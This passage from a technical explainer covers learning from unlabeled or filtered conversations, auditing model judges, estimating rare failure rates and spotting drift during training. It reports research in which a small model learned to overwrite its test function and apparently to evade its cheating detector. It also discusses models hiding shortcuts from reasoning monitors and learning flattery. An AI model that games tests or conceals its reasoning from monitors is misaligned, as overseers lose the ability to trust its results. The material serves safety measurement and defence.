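The last two rows show how much the method depends on good responses. Without the instructions that made the model's own samples harmless, almost all of the improvement in harmfulness disappeared. D²O therefore needs a reliable way to produce good behavior, even though it needs no human labels for it. In a test on another model, replacing the samples with better ones selected by GPT-4o raised helpfulness substantially and changed harmfulness little. A developer with 1,500 labeled good conversations already has some good responses to use.

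Duan and colleagues used human labels and acknowledge that they did not study errors among the negatives. Their results therefore don't show how well D²O would work on conversations a filter removed, when one in seven of them is good.

In reinforcement learning, the developer can penalize flagged responses or screen them out so they have no effect on the update. Researchers compared the two by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function testing its code. Without a countermeasure, the trained model exploited the loophole about 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%.

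The choice between penalties and screening mattered more with an imperfect detector. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection, but the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs that used screening. When a detector screens out most responses, the few cheating ones it misses make up a large share of what remains and dominate the update. However, at the same detector accuracy, penalties lowered coding performance by about two percentage points more than screening did, probably because they also punished honest solutions. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied widely between runs.

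A model may also learn to evade the detector. In the runs where Qwen3-4B learned to cheat, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and the end of training. In one run, the model's responses became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. The runs were too few to establish that evasion caused the drop.

Whether the filter reads the model's written reasoning also matters. If a penalty for taking shortcuts applies to that reasoning too, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and unmentioned shortcuts would be harder to detect.

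This risk complicates the lesson from the GPT-4o-mini experiment, where suspicious reasoning probably made honest answers harmful to train on. Filtering out such reasoning doesn't penalize it directly, but still favors reasoning that doesn't mention cheating. A filter that reads reasoning is safer when used to find conversations for people to review. The developer can then correct the task or prompt that led the model to consider cheating.

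### Choosing what to do

The options differ in what they do with the filter's mistakes and with its correct removals.

| Option | The 600 good conversations | The 3,600 bad conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Lost | Teach the model nothing |
| Tag | Stay in training under the wrong tag | Help the model recognize bad behavior, but also show it how to produce it |
| Rewrite | Usually replaced by other good answers | Supply difficult prompts with good answers |
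| Penalize | Become less likely | Become less likely |

Whether to penalize removed conversations depends on the filter's precision, the share of removals that are really bad. In the running example, the filter removes six bad conversations for every good one, so penalizing makes sense unless suppressing a good response does more than six times the harm of leaving a bad one alone. On overdose questions, it removes 90 bad conversations and 400 good ones. Penalizing is then justified only if leaving a bad response alone does at least 4.4 times the harm of suppressing a good one, and suppressing good advice in an emergency is dangerous.

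The developer can raise precision by penalizing only conversations that score above a second, stricter threshold. Suppose half of the bad conversations and only 1% of the good ones do. That gives 2,060 conversations, 97% of them bad, which are reasonable negatives. Of the other 2,140 removed conversations, 25% are good, so this group is a better candidate for rewriting or discarding.

How much a filter should remove depends on how much harm a missed bad conversation could do. If a single one could teach the model something dangerous, it is worth removing more good conversations to catch it, then rewriting the removed ones to restore the missing topics. A looser filter keeps more of the good data and makes sense when a missed conversation would only make some answers a little worse.

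Discarding the removed conversations is reasonable when the model never has to recognize the behavior in them, as with garbled text. A model that must refuse scams, warn about dangerous doses or moderate other people's messages needs some examples of the bad behavior in its training data, preferably rewritten to explain what is wrong. Developers who control pretraining can tag the conversations instead.

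The developer should keep removed conversations but not train on them until reviewers have measured the filter's precision on each important topic. Restoring a good conversation to the training set later is easier than undoing the effects of penalizing it.

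## Measuring failures without labeled failures

Developers normally test a classifier on examples that people have labeled good and bad. If they have no labeled bad conversations and count the unlabeled ones as bad instead, a useful classifier can look almost worthless.

### Correcting the error rates

Suppose a classifier accepts 1,350 of the 1,500 labeled conversations in the running example and 6,600 of all 10,000.

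| | Unlabeled counted as bad | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good conversations accepted (recall) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of bad conversations accepted (false-acceptance rate) | 62% | 30% |
| Share of accepted conversations that are good (precision) | 20% | 82% |

The first column treats 5,250 accepted unlabeled conversations as mistakes, although most of them are hidden positives. Under SCAR, the labeled conversations are a random sample of the good ones, so the classifier accepts about 90% of all good conversations. Those make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the log. The other 12% of the log that it accepts must be bad, and bad conversations are 40% of the log:

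false-acceptance rate = (0.66 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.30

precision = (0.6 × 0.9) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derive these corrections in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. The acceptance rate and the share of good conversations must come from the same pool. A developer can use 66% and 60% for the whole log, or 62% and 53% for the 8,500 unlabeled conversations. Combining 62% with 60% gives an incorrect false-acceptance rate of 19%.

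The result is sensitive to α:

| Assumed α | False-acceptance rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 95% |

The earlier audit of 200 conversations put α between 0.54 and 0.66, so the false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from 19% to 38%. Chance variation in the 1,500 labels changes that rate by only about two percentage points either way, so a better estimate of α would narrow the range more than additional labels would.

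The correction fails if SCAR does not hold. In the earlier example, users labeled 1,100 of 2,000 good chats but only 400 of 4,000 good factual answers. If the classifier accepts 98% of the good chats and 68% of the good factual answers, it accepts 90% of the labeled conversations but only 78% of all good ones. The actual false-acceptance rate is then 48%, but the formula still gives 30%.

Jain and colleagues also give a version for labels that are sometimes wrong. If 5% of the labeled conversations are actually bad, the same counts imply that the classifier accepts 93% of good conversations and 25% of bad ones. This version assumes that the mislabeled conversations are a random sample of the bad ones. Users who praise bad answers probably favor the pleasant ones, so the assumption is doubtful for thumbs-up data.

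### Correcting the area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures how well a classifier ranks conversations, whatever threshold the developer later chooses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

If the developer compares labeled conversations with unlabeled ones, 53% of the comparisons are between two good conversations. Under SCAR, the labeled one wins half of those, so

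measured area = share / 2 + (1 − share) × true area

where "share" is the share of good conversations in the unlabeled pool. A true area of 0.90 looks like 0.53/2 + 0.47 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69, and even a perfect classifier would measure only 0.74. Working backward from 0.69 gives 0.85 if the share is 46% and 0.97 if it is 60%, the two ends of the audit's range.

This formula also requires SCAR. In the example of chats and factual answers, a classifier that scored every chat above every factual answer could get a higher measured area only because most of the labels are on chats.

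### Choosing between models

Choosing the better of two classifiers is easier than measuring either one, because some comparisons do not require α. Bekker and Davis show that if two classifiers accept the same share of the labeled conversations, the one that accepts less of the log has the lower false-acceptance rate. For example, a second classifier that also accepts 90% of the labeled conversations but only 60% of the log is better than the first, whatever α is. With α = 0.6, its false-acceptance rate is 15%.

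When recall differs, a common criterion is

recall² / share of the log accepted

This equals precision times recall, divided by α. Since α is the same for every model, the criterion ranks models by precision times recall even when α is unknown.

Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend two other criteria. One is the measured ROC area, which under SCAR rises and falls with the true area. The other, proxy accuracy, does need α:

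proxy accuracy = 2α × recall + share of the log rejected

The score exceeds the true accuracy by exactly α. The original classifier scores 1.2 × 0.90 + 0.34 = 1.42, so its accuracy is 82%. A stricter classifier that accepts 80% of good conversations and 53% of the log scores 1.43, for an accuracy of 83%. With α set to 0.66, the top of the audit's range, the original classifier would score slightly higher. An error in α can therefore change which classifier is chosen when two have similar scores but different recall.

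All these criteria assume SCAR, and the developer should compute them on conversations that neither model trained on.

### The 2025 benchmark of PU methods

Many papers on PU learning tuned their methods with labeled negatives, which a developer in this situation does not have. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore compared 17 methods using validation data with only positives and unlabeled examples. They used two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNette) and two of written characters, and divided the photographs into positives and negatives in more than one way. They trained each method with randomly chosen settings, used each criterion to select a version, and tested that version on fully labeled data. The table shows the accuracy of the versions selected using proxy accuracy.

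| Method | CIFAR-10, first task | CIFAR-10, second task | ImageNette, first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PU risk (2015) | 80.2% | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| The same, labeled positives added back to the pool | 85.9% | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-negative PU risk (2017) | 82.0% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, labeled positives added back | 85.5% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| CVIR (2021), which drops likely positives from the pool | 85.5% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
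| Dist-PU (2022), labeled positives added back | 87.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Best of all methods | 87.1% | 79.1% | 78.8% |

No method was best on all three tasks. Dist-PU was best on the first but well behind on the other two. CVIR, the training step in Garg and colleagues' (TED)ⁿ, stayed within two points of the best method on all three. The non-negative risk from 2017 stayed within about two and a half points after the researchers adapted it to single-pool data.

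Adding the labeled examples back often mattered more than the choice of method. Without this adaptation, two-sample methods lost accuracy as the number of labeled positives grew. If users had labeled 4,500 of the 6,000 good conversations in the running example, only 27% of the unlabeled conversations would be good, well below the 60% that a two-sample method assumes. On the second task, though, the adaptation lowered Dist-PU's accuracy from 73.5% to 72.6%.

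Selecting models without labeled negatives usually worked. On the first task, most methods lost less than three points of accuracy compared with selecting by true labels, but Holistic-PU, a method from 2023, fell from 82% to 50%, which is chance. The selection criterion also has to match the goal. Selecting by measured ROC area produced a P3MIX-E model that ranked the images well, with a true area of 0.93, but had 50% accuracy because its threshold was wrong. ROC area alone is therefore a poor criterion for a developer who needs accept-or-reject decisions.

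The benchmark is useful mainly for its warnings about procedure. Its labeled examples were a random sample of the positives, so the results do not show which methods work best with labels from users.

### Auditing model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge answers because human judges are too slow and expensive. Two 2026 papers use positive-unlabeled (PU) learning to find out when such a judge is wrong. In both, the judge picks the better of two answers. A comparison is positive if the judge's choice agrees with a human's, whether or not the chosen answer is good. It is negative if they disagree, and unlabeled if no human has checked it.

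*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* corrects a judge as follows:

1. Turn both answers into embeddings with a reward model, and subtract the loser's embedding from the winner's. The result is a direction of improvement.
2. Do this for the human-checked comparisons, using the human's choice of winner, and for the unchecked ones, using the judge's choice.
3. Match a fraction of the unchecked directions to the checked ones so that the total distance is as small as possible. The fraction comes from how often the judge agrees with humans on held-out comparisons.
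4. Reverse the judge's choice wherever the match is weak.

With Mistral 7B as the judge, agreement with humans rose by 8 to 26 percentage points across six types of question. With Qwen2.5 7B, it rose by 2 to 7 points on four types and fell by less than one point on two. With Llemma 7B, a mathematics model, it rose by about 3 points on two types and fell by 12 points on another.

The method's largest gain raised Mistral's agreement with humans in that category from 37.6% to 63.5% of comparisons. This is only slightly better than reversing every one of Mistral's choices, which would have reached about 62% because the comparisons excluded ties.

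Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) warn in *AURA* that fixing the positive and unlabeled groups at the start can preserve the judge's bias, since those groups may have come from the judge. Their method keeps revising its estimate of whether each choice is right and asks people to check uncertain ones. In simulations, it raised the judge's accuracy from 74% to 84–85%, whether the human checks were random or depended on the comparison's features.

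On real coding questions, AURA raised GPT-5.4's agreement with humans from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human checks. Ordinary classifiers trained on 590 checks made agreement worse. For Qwen, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, though results varied by almost ten points between runs. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing checks at random instead of by uncertainty lowered final agreement only from 66.9% to 66.4%. Random checks may be better because they also give an unbiased estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

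Before relying on either method, a developer can have people review a random sample of the choices that method reversed. The method helps only if more than half of its reversals are right. Even a judge that always agreed with humans would repeat their mistakes, such as preferring flattering answers.

### Using a few confirmed failures

The audit used to estimate α also supplies labeled negatives. Of the 200 unlabeled conversations in the running example, reviewers judged 94 to be bad. If the classifier accepts 28 of those, its false-acceptance rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This estimate is roughly as precise as the one from the corrected formula with the audit's range for α, and it does not assume SCAR. A random audit is therefore usually the better way to test a classifier when reviewers can recognize failures.

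Confirmed failures can also enter training. In the notation of the PU risk, B₋ is the average loss on bad conversations, which the developer can now estimate directly as well as by subtraction. *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) combines the two estimates:

risk = α · G₊ + w · (1 − α) · B₋ + (1 − w) · (U₋ − α · G₋)

This is the PU risk when w = 0 and ordinary supervised learning when w = 1. Values in between use both the 94 confirmed failures and the whole pool. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) notes that the combined estimate varies less than an estimate from labeled data alone. The developer can apply the non-negative correction to everything after α · G₊.

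### When failures are rare

If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, the chance that 300 random conversations contain none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no failures in 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of conversations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
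| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The 1% limit also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half, finding no failures in 300 conversations is compatible with a rate of 2%.

A test that finds no failures gives no lower limit above zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even exact confidence intervals usually start at zero when failures are rare, so they cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

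*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should change a developer's estimate of the failure rate. If the developer initially thinks rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only to 44%, while a single failure in the 520 prompts would raise it to 61%. Benchmarks of this size are adequate for common failures but provide almost no information about rare ones.

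Testing only one answer per prompt can also miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Some of these could be mistakes by the model that judged the answers, since a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 answers would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the judge flagged only 18% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B, so its false alarm rate is probably lower than one in 10,000.

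### Searching for rare failures

Developers can find rare failures faster by looking where they are likely, for example by having testers write difficult prompts. Kaur shows that the value of a search depends on how much its success rate differs between unsafe and acceptable models, not just on how high that rate is. If a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If it finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, the probability falls only to 40%.

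The failures a search finds are not a random sample. Suppose testers try 200 overdose questions and the model fails on 20. The 10% failure rate applies only to those questions. If the testers drew them at random from real overdose questions, which are 6% of traffic, failures of this kind affect about 0.6% of all conversations. If the testers invented the questions, the failures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

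Using such finds as B₋ in the combined risk would make the classifier treat overdose failures as typical of all bad behavior. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (2018) addresses this by treating the known negatives as only part of the bad class and using the unlabeled data for the rest. For measurement, it is simpler to keep targeted finds as a separate test that every new version must pass.

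A developer with full access to the model can turn a targeted search into a rate. Angell and colleagues adjust the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from this version, and weight each failure by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

If 200 of 1,000 answers sampled from the unsafe version are failures and their average weight is 0.0005, the real model's failure rate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can miss failures that the real model produces but the unsafe version rarely does.

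Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure whether safety training made a failure rarer. One of their models had learned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs each, the models from before and after this training typically showed no failures, and telling their rates apart directly took a few hundred thousand runs. ALE works as follows:

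1. Compare the word probabilities of the two models to see what the training changed.
2. Reverse that change and keep going past the original model, until failures become common.
3. Use unlabeled outputs to choose how far to go, then label about 1,000 outputs at that point.
4. Calculate from the failing outputs how quickly the failure rate falls as the amplification decreases, and extend the trend back to the trained model.

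Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000. But the trend may not continue in a straight line, and the tests used only failures that a program could recognize. ALE also can't discover failures that nobody has defined.

### Warning signs during training

Some problems are gradual changes in behavior that no test was designed to catch. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that no evaluation score had dropped. The company had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop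 in training spread the habit to other responses.

Goblins are mostly harmless, but a reward can spread flattery or false confidence in the same way. Comparing each new version's answers to a fixed set of prompts with the previous version's would reveal several kinds of drift:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase or style becomes more common | The reward favors it | Which words changed most in frequency, including ones nobody thought to track |
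| Refusals fall on requests that call for one | The labeled set contains few refusals | A separate set of prompts that the model should refuse |
| Refusals rise on harmless requests | The filter or reward model reacts to topics | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
| Answers grow steadily longer | The reward depends on length | Reviewers' ratings of long and short answers |
| Several answers to one prompt become alike | The policy is copying a narrow set of examples | The variety of answers before and after training |
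| Held-out labeled conversations score below those used in training | The reward model has memorized its examples | An earlier version of the reward model |

These changes can be hard to see in an average. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 prompts called for a refusal and the model refused 400 of them. If it refused only 200, the overall share of bad conversations would rise from 40% to 42%, too little for an audit of 200 conversations to detect. A separate test of 100 prompts that call for a refusal would show refusals falling from about 80 to about 40.

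The classifier may accept more answers because the policy has improved or because the policy has learned to produce failures that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier accepted 66% of the original log and accepts 80% of a new policy's answers. If its error rates have not changed, about 83% of the new answers are good. But if the share of good answers is still 60% and recall is still 90%, the classifier now accepts 65% of the bad answers. Distinguishing these cases requires a fresh random audit of the new policy's answers.
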